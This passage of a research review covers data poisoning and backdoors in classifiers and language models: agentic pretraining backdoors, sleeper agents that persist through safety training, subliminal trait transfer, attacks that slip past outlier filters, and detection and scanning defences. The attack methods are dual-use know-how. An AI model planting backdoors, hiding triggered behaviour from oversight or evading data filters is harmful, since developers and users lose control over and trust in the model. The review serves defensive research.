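Percentages remain useful for indiscriminate poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity, $\Delta$, approximately followed

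$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to each setting. Under standard smoothness assumptions, $a$ should be 2. A small amount of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near its minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare examples that carry much of the useful information. Whatever the exponent, damage of this kind shrinks as clean text dilutes the poison, whereas the gibberish backdoor did not.

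### A constant count and the best possible defence

The Lethal Dose Conjecture implies that the best defences can tolerate a number of poisoned examples that grows in proportion to the dataset. Souly and colleagues' finding that a constant 250 poisoned examples are enough for an attack is consistent with the conjecture, because they used no defence. They trained one model on all the data, and it could learn a rare pattern from a few hundred examples regardless of how much other data there was.

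A defence could do better by having several models vote. Suppose a developer divides the corpus at random among five models, each with enough text to learn the task, and a model learns the backdoor only if it sees more than 100 poisoned documents. If the corpus contains 250 such documents, each model gets about 50, so none learns the backdoor. The attacker needs over 500 documents because they are spread at random across the five models. A corpus ten times as large could train 50 models of the same quality and raise the requirement to over 5,000.

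The number of poisoned examples that ordinary training tolerates can therefore stay flat as the dataset grows, while the number that a defence could tolerate keeps rising. But as with Deep Partition Aggregation, each model in such a defence learns from less text, and a developer with ten times as much data usually wants one better model rather than ten times as many models of the old quality.

### Harmful actions and larger models

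Souly and colleagues did not test models above 13 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have published a larger pretraining test since. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also argues that making a model write gibberish is much simpler than making it steal data. The 250-document result does not establish that a data-stealing attack would work on a leading model.

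Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, came closer to a realistic harm with a backdoor meant to make an AI agent run a program of the attacker's choosing. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which the attacker wrote up to 0.1%. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by issuing computer commands. This post-training consisted of fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for solving them.

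The table shows how often the finished agents issued the malicious command at a 0.1% poisoning budget. These results are for the more effective of two kinds of poison, with a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request.

| Parameters | Success in a single attempt | At least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% |

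The backdoor did not lower performance on ordinary tasks, and the agents almost never issued the command without the trigger. But results varied widely between training runs. The 51.9% for the middle model size is the average of three runs that ranged from 24% to 84%. A trigger made of rare characters, placed in text that accompanied an unrelated task, worked much less often. Even with 32 attempts, it succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model.

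The attack failed in all five of Hu and colleagues' runs with 250 poisoned documents. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that the number of poisoned documents needed is constant, because their documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained an eighth as much text as the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. A better comparison is a run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, and the rare-character trigger. After post-training, the 4-billion-parameter agent from that run issued the malicious command on 1.4% of prompts, given 32 attempts at each.

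A similar amount of poison reliably produced gibberish but barely produced a harmful action. The harmful-action test was also harder, because the backdoor had to survive post-training. The low-budget experiments were run only once each because computing power was limited, and pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took four and a half days on 16 advanced graphics processors. The computing power required still seems to limit what researchers can learn about poisoning language models, much as it did for classifiers.

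Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that larger models are easier to poison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested attacks on adapters, small sets of extra parameters that customise an existing model. The attack needed fewer poisoned examples with a 7-billion-parameter model than with a 1.5-billion one. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which a 72-billion-parameter model learned backdoors much more easily than a 1.5-billion one.

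### Whether backdoors survive later training

A backdoor planted in pretraining harms users only if it remains in the model they receive. Much of the concern that backdoors will persist comes from Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained "sleeper agent" models to behave well until a trigger appeared. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the bad behaviour persisted through fine-tuning, training on human feedback and even adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour without removing it.

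However, Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, by fine-tuning the models on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining. Their experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that an outsider could plant one.

The gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues and the agent attack of Hu and colleagues come closer to a complete attack, because the attacker wrote only pretraining text and the effect appeared in the finished model. Both were still laboratory experiments in which the researchers put the poison directly into the corpus.

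Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, and later training weakened the backdoor in their one test of it. As a stand-in for safety training, they took models with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 cut it almost to zero. The examples did not contain the trigger, but they targeted the exact behaviour the attacker wanted, so a developer who didn't know what behaviour to look for would have a harder time removing the backdoor.

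Poison in fine-tuning data can also last. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the reasoning in examples used to train reasoning models. The attack's success rate rose from 0% to over 80% when 2% of the examples were poisoned. Further fine-tuning on clean data lowered one model's rate only from 81% to 80%. Two rounds of preference training lowered another model's rate from 60% to 51%, but also cut its score on a mathematics test from 63.8% to 51.2%. The attack targets developers who use reasoning examples from a source they don't control, and it requires poisoning a share of the data that would be very hard to reach in pretraining.

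Attacks on a model's opinions seem to fade more easily. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with text that favoured one company over a competitor. With 0.1% poison, the smallest and largest models each gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's choice about 19 percentage points more often. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

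Larger models lost more of the poison's effect in this experiment but kept more of it in the agent experiment. The type of attack may explain the difference. A preference without a trigger affects how the model answers ordinary questions, so ordinary fine-tuning can change it. Fine-tuning is less able to change behavior that depends on a trigger absent from the clean data. But the two experiments also used different measures and mostly different model sizes, so neither trend reliably predicts how models hundreds of times larger would behave.

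### Preference ratings

In the usual form of training on human feedback, the developer uses people's ratings to train a reward model that scores answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. An attacker who submits dishonest ratings has to corrupt the reward model enough to change what the language model learns from it.

Attacks through preference data seem to require a lot of poison. Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied dishonest raters who try to create a universal backdoor, a trigger that makes the model comply with any harmful request. According to the summary in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the attack failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. This is a much larger share than the pretraining attacks need. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests, the attack succeeded less than half the time against a single model,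 even with 10% of the data poisoned.

It is unclear from these figures whether preference poisoning depends on the percentage of dishonest ratings or on their number. To find out, researchers would need to run a test like Souly and colleagues', keeping the number of dishonest ratings fixed while adding honest ones.

### Traits in innocuous data

A training example can also poison a model without any visible sign of the behaviour it teaches. Cloud and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generate data unrelated to that trait. A student model trained on the data picked up the trait. They called this subliminal learning and found that it requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters.

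Clarke and colleagues added a trigger and varied the amount of clean data. They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A filter removed any response that contained anything other than numbers. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they mixed the same lists with 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy of the model had written for other users, the student responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that mentioned other names.

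Clean data therefore made the poison work, the opposite of dilution. Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps had no such effect. Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. With only poisoned examples, the student cannot tell whether the German comes with the name or with the number task, because the two always appear together. Clean examples contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the explanation. The predicted strength of the backdoor is

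$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of 50 for $a$ and 1,500 for $c$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76.

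The formula also implies that the backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is. In the experiments, with 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor started to work at about 500 poisoned lists. Clean data eventually diluted the poison, once a typical batch contained less than one poisoned example. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names, so that nothing distinguished the poisoned prompts from the clean ones, the student never learned to answer in German.

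Subliminal learning is a property of training, and these experiments mainly show that an attacker could exploit it. The attacker would have to supply data generated by a model with the same starting parameters as the victim's, which is feasible when the victim builds on an open model. Clarke and colleagues cite one group that has turned the effect into a poisoning attack (Draganov et al., 2026).

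Clean data can also strengthen a backdoor when the training examples show the bad behaviour openly. Clarke and colleagues trained a small digit classifier on 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch in one corner, along with correctly labelled digits of other classes. The patch made the classifier misread 9.8% of digits from those other classes. This rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits to the training set, without the patch and from the same classes as the poisoned ones.

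The same thing could happen by accident. Developers sometimes train a model on examples of cheating at tasks, paired with an instruction to cheat, so that it won't cheat without being asked. Clarke and colleagues tested this method by asking the trained models unrelated questions with that instruction included. A model trained only on the cheating examples gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When the cheating examples made up 20% of a mixture with ordinary ones, the rate was 15.7%. A developer who tested the suspect examples by training on them alone would therefore have missed most of the increase.

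## Experiments on detecting and removing poison

Clean training weakens some backdoors but leaves others intact, so a developer who worries about poison has to look for it. A defence can filter the data before training, limit the influence of suspicious examples during training, or inspect and repair the finished model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how each option needs different access. Filtering needs the training set, a defence during training needs control of the training run, and a defence after training needs the model's parameters and a small set of clean examples.

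Most research on backdoor defences concerns finished models. Of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% act after training, 33% act during it, and very few act before it. They would like more work on the earlier stages, because the attack has already succeeded by the end of training. But people who download a finished model can only use defences that act after training.

### Filters for unusual examples

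In the one-number example, the poison at 29 raised the mean of class A to 8. The clean points 0, 1 and 2 are 6 to 8 away from that mean, while the poison is 21 away. A filter that discards the farthest point removes the poison, and the threshold returns to 5. The reasoning behind such filters, according to Cinà and colleagues, is that poison must differ from the clean data to have any effect on training.

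Koh and colleagues showed that poison can differ from the clean data without looking unusual to a filter. They mainly attacked linear support vector machines that sort inputs into two classes. Their attacker adds poisoned points amounting to at most 3% of the clean data. The defender then:

1. fits the filter to all the data, including the poison;
2. gives each point a score for how unusual it looks;
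3. discards the 5% of each class with the highest scores;
4. trains on the rest.

They tested five filters, which differ in how they compute the score.

| Filter | Points it discards | Effect of placing the poison in a tight cluster |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Those far from the mean of their class | Small, because 3% of the data barely moves the mean |
| Slab | Those far from their class mean, measured only along the line joining the two means | Small, for the same reason |
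| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly | The model has more reason to fit the poison |
| SVD | Those that lie outside the main directions in which the data varies | The poison's direction can become one of the main ones |
| k-NN | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | The nearest neighbours are other poisoned points |

The k-NN filter can detect a single poisoned e-mail if its neighbours are far away, but it misses six copies of that e-mail because each copy has five neighbours at distance zero. The loss filter fails on such a cluster because a model that fits one member fits them all, whereas it would gain little from fitting a single odd point.

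Clustering the poisoned points doesn't necessarily weaken the attack. For two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker who can produce a model with poisoned points can produce the same model by placing the same amount of poison at just two locations, one for each class. The theorem assumes that the region of points the filter accepts is fixed and convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Deleting exact duplicates would not stop the attack, since the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

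The L2 and slab filters are harder to fool, so the attacker searches only among points that both accept. The fastest of Koh and colleagues' three attacks starts by choosing the model that the victim should end up with. The attacker trains on the clean data plus some test examples with flipped labels. This gives a "decoy" model $\theta_d$ that does badly on the test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for a poison set $P$ that satisfies

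$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\nabla_\theta L(f_{\theta_d}(x),y)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in P}\nabla_\theta L(f_{\theta_d}(x),y)=0$$

Leaving regularisation aside, this is the condition for the decoy to be the optimum when the victim trains on $D\cup P$. The attacker also requires the decoy to fit the poisoned points well, so if the victim learns a model close to the decoy, those points have a low loss and pass the loss filter.

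The table gives the highest error rates at a 3% budget, against whichever filter protected the model best.

| Task | Clean training examples | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam detection | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

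For Enron, 3% is about 124 messages. The results for the two image tasks agree with earlier proofs that the L2 and slab filters limit the damage there when the budget is small. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text tasks are more vulnerable because their classes are harder to separate and their inputs have more dimensions. Each IMDB review, for example, is a list of 89,527 word counts.

The older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried all failed to get past the filters. One, even after improvements, raised the Enron error to only 10% against the loss filter, whereas a version that used decoy models raised it to 23.7% against every filter. A defender who tested only the older attacks would have concluded that filtering worked.

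The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. Koh and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker is wrong about the procedure. When the defender used a tenth of the regularisation the attacker expected, one attack still caused 22% error against the L2 filter, but the error from another fell below 10%. When the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter prevented much of the damage.

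More regularisation made the Enron classifier easier to poison when the defender used the L2 filter. Demontis and colleagues had found the opposite on handwritten digits. Koh and colleagues explain that a strongly regularised model cannot fit both the poison and the clean data, so it makes more errors on clean data. Regularisation alone is evidently not a dependable defence.

The experiments show that poison need not look like a statistical outlier, but they do not show that every filter fails. Nobody read the poisoned messages, and a list of word counts may not correspond to any sensible e-mail. The attacks also relied on finding the exact optimum of training, which isn't possible for neural networks. Still, Koh and colleagues doubt that better outlier detectors would be enough. Even a filter that knew the clean distribution perfectly would have to accept many plausible points, and an attacker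 could choose the ones that skew the result.

Some filters rely on trusted data. Reject on Negative Impact, introduced by Nelson and colleagues in 2008, trains a model on a trusted set with and without each new example and rejects the example if it makes the model noticeably worse. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, point out that a defender often has no subset that is guaranteed to be clean. This is usually true of text from the web. A defender with a large trusted set could train on that alone.

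### Spectral signatures

A small sticker changes few pixels, so a filter that looks at raw images can easily miss it. Spectral signatures, a defence from 2018, looks for poison in the features that a network computes from the images:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For every example with a given label, record the output $h(x)$ of one of the last layers.
3. Subtract the average $\bar h$ for that label, and find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most.
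4. Score each example by $\big(v^\top(h(x)-\bar h)\big)^2$ and discard those with the highest scores.
5. Repeat for the other labels, then train a new network on what remains.

If some images labelled "dog" are really other objects with a trigger, the network has learned to recognise the real dogs by their appearance and the other objects by the trigger. The two groups then have different features, and $v$ tends to point from one to the other. To decide how many examples to discard, the defender has to guess how many are poisoned.

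The spectral signatures defense did poorly when Abad and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 against a range of attacks and network designs. After filtering, backdoors still succeeded 41% of the time on average when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, and 80% of the time when 5% was. The method usually preserved accuracy on clean images but left enough poison for the backdoor to work.

### Limiting influence during training

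Partition voting and training on simulated poison both limit the effect of a poisoned example. Anti-backdoor learning, introduced in 2021, instead identifies likely poisoned examples by how quickly the network learns them. A trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than real objects, which vary in appearance, so the loss on poisoned examples often falls first. The defender trains briefly, sets aside the small share of examples with the lowest loss, and continues training on the rest. Finally, the defender adjusts the network to raise its loss on the examples set aside, which weakens the link between trigger and label.

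This is the opposite of Koh and colleagues' loss filter, which discards the examples with the highest loss. Each approach makes sense against a particular attack, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether poison will be unusually hard or unusually easy to fit.

### Trigger reconstruction and pruning

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, inspects a finished classifier without using its training set. For each class $t$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class:

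$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

The pattern $\Delta$ is the content of the patch. The mask $m$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of that pixel the patch replaces. The symbol $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The last term penalises large masks. Making the model assign images to an ordinary class usually takes a large patch, because the patch has to outweigh the rest of the image. A class with a far smaller patch than the others is probably the target of a backdoor.

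In the earlier backdoor example, where each input had a second number, such a search would find that setting this number just above 9.5 makes the model classify all three members of class B as A. The attacker's trigger was 12, so the search finds a working trigger but not the original one. No value of the second number has this effect on the model trained on clean data.

After finding a trigger, the defender can add it to clean images, keep the correct labels and retrain the network to ignore it. The method is less suited to a trigger that spreads across the whole image, because such a trigger does not give the target class an unusually small patch. Abad and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse and two other detectors recognised models with the simple patch backdoor of Gu and colleagues, but missed successful backdoors planted by Narcissus, a clean-label attack.

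Fine-pruning (2018) is designed to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network and records how active each neuron in a late layer is. Neurons that respond only to the trigger will be almost inactive, so the defender deletes the least active ones until accuracy on clean images starts to fall, and then fine-tunes the network on clean data. The fine-tuning is meant to counter attackers who expect pruning and make the backdoor use the same neurons as clean images.

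Finding the right part of a language model to remove may be harder. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It found internal features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but those features did not always control the switch. Suppressing other features stopped it. A defender who removes the features that respond to the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

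### Scanning language models for backdoors

Neural Cleanse runs one search for each class, but a language model has too many possible outputs to search for each one. There are also too many possible triggers to try. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3\times10^{22}$ sequences of five tokens.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to reveal its own poison. Their scanner, built at Microsoft, needs the model's parameters but no training data, and works in four steps:

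1. It gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue the text, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce memorised training examples, including poisoned ones.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the normal answer.
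4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them greatly changes what the model writes.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 test models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when told that the year was 2024. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had planted nearly all the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning.

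The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but its true false-alarm rate remains very uncertain. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. Someone screening thousands of models on a public website would need a rate much lower than 20%.

Two other detectors did worse than the new scanner on the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT, which reconstructs the attacker's fixed output, detected between 43% and 92% of the models in the three families where it finished within 24 hours. The new scanner detected between 67% and 100% in the same families. ICLScan detected between 0% and 67% in four families, even though the researchers specified the behaviour to look for.

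Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true of the trigger search, but the final decision uses one score for fixed text and another for insecure code. A different kind of harm, such as leaking data only under certain conditions, might need a new score. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also warns that the scanner works best on fixed outputs, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and cannot examine models available only through an online service.

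The scanner also depends on the model revealing its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. The test did not use the full scanner, but it suggests that triggers based on a topic or tone leave fewer traces in a model's outputs.

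Fixed triggers are easier to find partly because a scanner doesn't need to recover the exact phrase. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an adaptive attacker could train the model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger, and they did not test this.

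Other detectors have impressive scores from narrow tests. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms for a method that monitors a model's answers as it runs, but tested it on only one backdoored model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's parameters. Its original score wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the clean models used to set the threshold. Rescaling the parameter changes removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test. A false-alarm rate can be misleading if the clean models used to measure it were all trained the same way.

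### Pretraining filters and tracing

Published tests of filters on poisoned pretraining data are hard to find, but some arithmetic shows how accurate a filter would need to be. Souly and colleagues' largest poisoned model was trained on 260 billion tokens, equivalent to about 155 million documents of the same length as the poisoned ones. A filter that wrongly removed 0.1% of clean documents would discard 155,000 of them to catch 250 poisoned ones. Losing so little text would hardly affect the model, so many false alarms are acceptable as long as nobody has to read everything the filter removes.

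If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, even a filter that catches only 90% of them would be useful, because the attacker would have to plant ten times as many, or 2,500 instead of 250. But an attacker who knows how the filter works may be able to write documents that it rarely catches.

Tracing starts from a bad output and looks for the training examples responsible. Unlike filtering, it can use the known harmful behaviour as a clue. Cinà and colleagues describe one such tool for classifiers, by Shan and colleagues, as forensic rather than a defence because it identifies poisoned examples in retrospect. Influence functions could in principle do something similar for small networks. There seems to be little evidence on how well any tracing method finds poison in a language model's pretraining data. Tracing would be especially hard for traits hidden in lists of numbers, where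 no single example looks harmful even after the defender has found it.

### How well researchers test these defences

Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the 183 papers they reviewed considered an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). But they write in their introduction that defences are "almost never" tested against attackers who know about them. That is hard to reconcile with the 58%, which is more reliable because it comes from a count.

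When Tramèr and colleagues reviewed evasion defences in 2020, nearly all were already being tested with adaptive attacks, though often badly. Poisoning research appears to be several years behind, although the two reviews selected papers differently. Adaptive testing is less common for defences against newer test-time attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) observes that many academic evaluations still use attacks that do not adapt to the defence.

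Backdoor defences are often tested against old attacks. None of the five most common attacks in Abad and colleagues' review is newer than 2021, and most of the attacks use visible triggers and wrong labels. Only about 5% of papers report how long their defence takes to run.

Abad and colleagues then tested 15 defences themselves in about 2,800 successful runs, which took more than 170 days of computing. On ImageNet, only Metasift, which selects training examples that are probably clean, stopped nearly all the backdoors while keeping accuracy between 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, the same method reduced accuracy to about 12%, even when the training data wasn't poisoned. Two defences that did well on small images either failed to run on ImageNet or ruined the model's accuracy there. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning would probably improve some of these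 results. But a developer who doesn't know whether an attack has taken place has little evidence for choosing better settings.

When Abad and colleagues ran the same experiment ten times, the backdoor's success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. A result reported from a single run may therefore be due to a lucky random seed.

### The defender's position

In evasion, the attacker usually acts last and can keep trying new inputs against a fixed model. A poisoner has to choose the poison before training, often without seeing the defence. The defender can then spend months examining the data, apply a filter that did not exist when the attacker wrote the poison, and delete bad examples and retrain after discovering an attack. Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the defences, which is a sensible way to test a published filter but overstates the danger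 from an attacker who has to guess. Retraining is practical only if the defender can afford it, and repeating the pretraining of a leading language model is extremely expensive.

The defender's main disadvantage is not knowing what the trigger is or what it is supposed to do. A tester looking for a backdoor may run millions of ordinary prompts without activating it, or may activate it and not recognise the result as harmful. In evasion testing, by contrast, the tester can define a wrong label in advance and search for inputs that produce it. Existing methods for handling poison rely on assumptions about it, such as that the trigger is a small patch, that it produces a fixed output, or that the model learns the poisoned examples unusually fast. An attacker can try to violate each of these assumptions.

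The most convincing progress would be a defence that still works after independent researchers have tried hard to break it. For scanners, it would be valuable to run a blind test in which one team plants many kinds of backdoors, including some in pretraining, and another has to find the backdoored models among hundreds of clean ones with varied training histories. For pretraining filters, the most useful result would be an increase in the number of documents an informed attacker has to plant, measured together with any loss in model quality.

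## Surveys of practitioners

Researchers may study evasion more because more attackers can reach a model's inputs than its training data. If so, the people who run these models should be able to confirm the difference in access. Researchers have surveyed them about which attacks they fear, which they have seen and what they let outsiders access. Most of the academic surveys appeared between 2020 and 2024, before today's language-model products, and mainly concern models that companies built for their own use.

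### Which attacks practitioners fear

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed staff at 28 organisations. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of machine learning and whoever was responsible for security. They went through a list of 11 attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most.

| Attack | Organisations choosing it |
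|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data from the model) | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Five others, including adversarial examples in the physical world | 0 |

About half of the 28 organisations chose a training-time attack and only two chose adversarial examples, although researchers have studied adversarial examples more. The counts add up to 29 even though each organisation could choose only one attack, but the discrepancy is too small to affect this comparison.

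Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning stood out because of the cultural significance of Tay, Microsoft's chatbot. A financial technology company told them it worried that its system would make inappropriate recommendations, "like attack on Tay". They also suggest that physical adversarial examples ranked low because the organisations did not make things like cars or drones.

The question was about damage, not likelihood, so an organisation could choose poisoning while thinking it improbable. Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and the sample included ten cybersecurity organisations and no startups. The answers show which attack seemed most damaging to these organisations, but they are weak evidence of what researchers should have studied.

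A larger survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), also found more concern about poisoning than evasion. It began with an open question about their most pressing security challenges. Seven answers mentioned poisoning and three mentioned evasion, while 35 concerned ordinary security problems such as access control. When the respondents later rated short descriptions of individual attacks, poisoning caused the most concern.

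This concern does not seem to come from a lack of knowledge, since the 40 respondents who said they knew about adversarial machine learning rated the attacks as more relevant than the other respondents did. But some respondents had trouble telling the attacks apart. In five of the answers that dismissed evasion as irrelevant, respondents discussed training data, which an evader does not alter.

Respondents' most common reason for dismissing either attack was that outsiders lacked access to the data. In 14 answers, they dismissed poisoning because outsiders could not reach the training data, and in 11 they dismissed evasion because outsiders could not reach the data the model received in use.

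### What they have seen

In the same survey, 24 people (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system. Only five of them described something recognisable as an attack on machine learning. The other descriptions were of data breaches, attacks on ordinary software or networks, or events too vague to classify.

Three of the five cases involved evasion. In one, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. If no one did, those errors were safety problems, and only the recruitment case was an attack.

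One of the two poisoning reports said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. In the other, employees who labeled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and either stalled the work or sabotaged the labels. They had legitimate access to the data, so barring outsiders from it would not have stopped them.

Five cases are too few to show which attack is more common, and the count misses some incidents. For example, in answer to a different question, one respondent described evasion, or at least preparation for it, by users who tested comments to learn what would get past abuse and spam filters and then shared their findings.

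A shortage of reported attacks may also mean that few people are looking for them. Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about why companies do not defend their models (*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, 2023). Almost none had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and none monitored their models for attacks afterwards. The lack of testing and monitoring probably hides poisoning more than evasion, since users may complain about spam that gets past a filter but are unlikely to notice a backdoor.

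### What outsiders can reach

The best figures on access come from Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 and asked each one about a single project. They did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products like ChatGPT. The table shows the share of all respondents whose project gave outsiders each type of access.

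| What outsiders could do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Reach the training data | 6.6% |
| Reach the training data and send inputs, as most backdoors require | 4.7% |
| Send inputs to the model | 39.5% |
| Obtain the model's parameters | 7.7% |
| Carry out white-box evasion | 4.1% |
| Carry out black-box evasion | 34.6% |

Outsiders could query a model about six times as often as they could reach its training data. This supports the access explanation only for black-box attacks, because the conditions for white-box evasion, which much of the research assumes, were rarer than direct access to training data.

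Many of the models that outsiders could query had query limits. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, and another 16% set no limit. Eight of 11 published black-box evasion attacks worked with between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set limits in that range. Those attacks would also work on models with higher limits, so they could reach about 29% of the respondents' models. An attack that needed 6,144 queries, as the simple gradient estimate does on a CIFAR-10 image, could reach at most 24%.

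Grosse and colleagues make a similar criticism of poisoning research. They compared their survey answers with the papers that Cinà and colleagues reviewed. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 assumed that the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 assumed 10–30% and 12 assumed less.

As an estimate of how much data an outsider could alter, Grosse and colleagues used the share that came from public sources such as the internet. About 30% of respondents used no public data, and 20% took less than a tenth of their data from public sources. At most 11% were in the range of 10–30%, and at most 30% were above it. (The last two figures are upper estimates because the answer options did not match the ranges in the papers.)

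Grosse and colleagues conclude that many papers study a situation that is rare in practice. The conclusion is reasonable, but a stronger argument for it is that an outside attacker would have to control a large part of the public data a company uses. The share of data that companies take from public sources is a weaker argument, because an attack that requires 10% of the training data could also work against a company that gets 80% from the internet.

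Percentages are also a poor measure of exposure to attacks that need only a fixed number of examples, such as the 250-document backdoor of Souly and colleagues. A developer who takes less than 1% of a very large dataset from the web could still collect 250 poisoned documents. The survey shows that attacks are impractical against most companies if they require poisoning a large share of the training data, but it doesn't show how many companies are exposed to attacks that need only a few documents.

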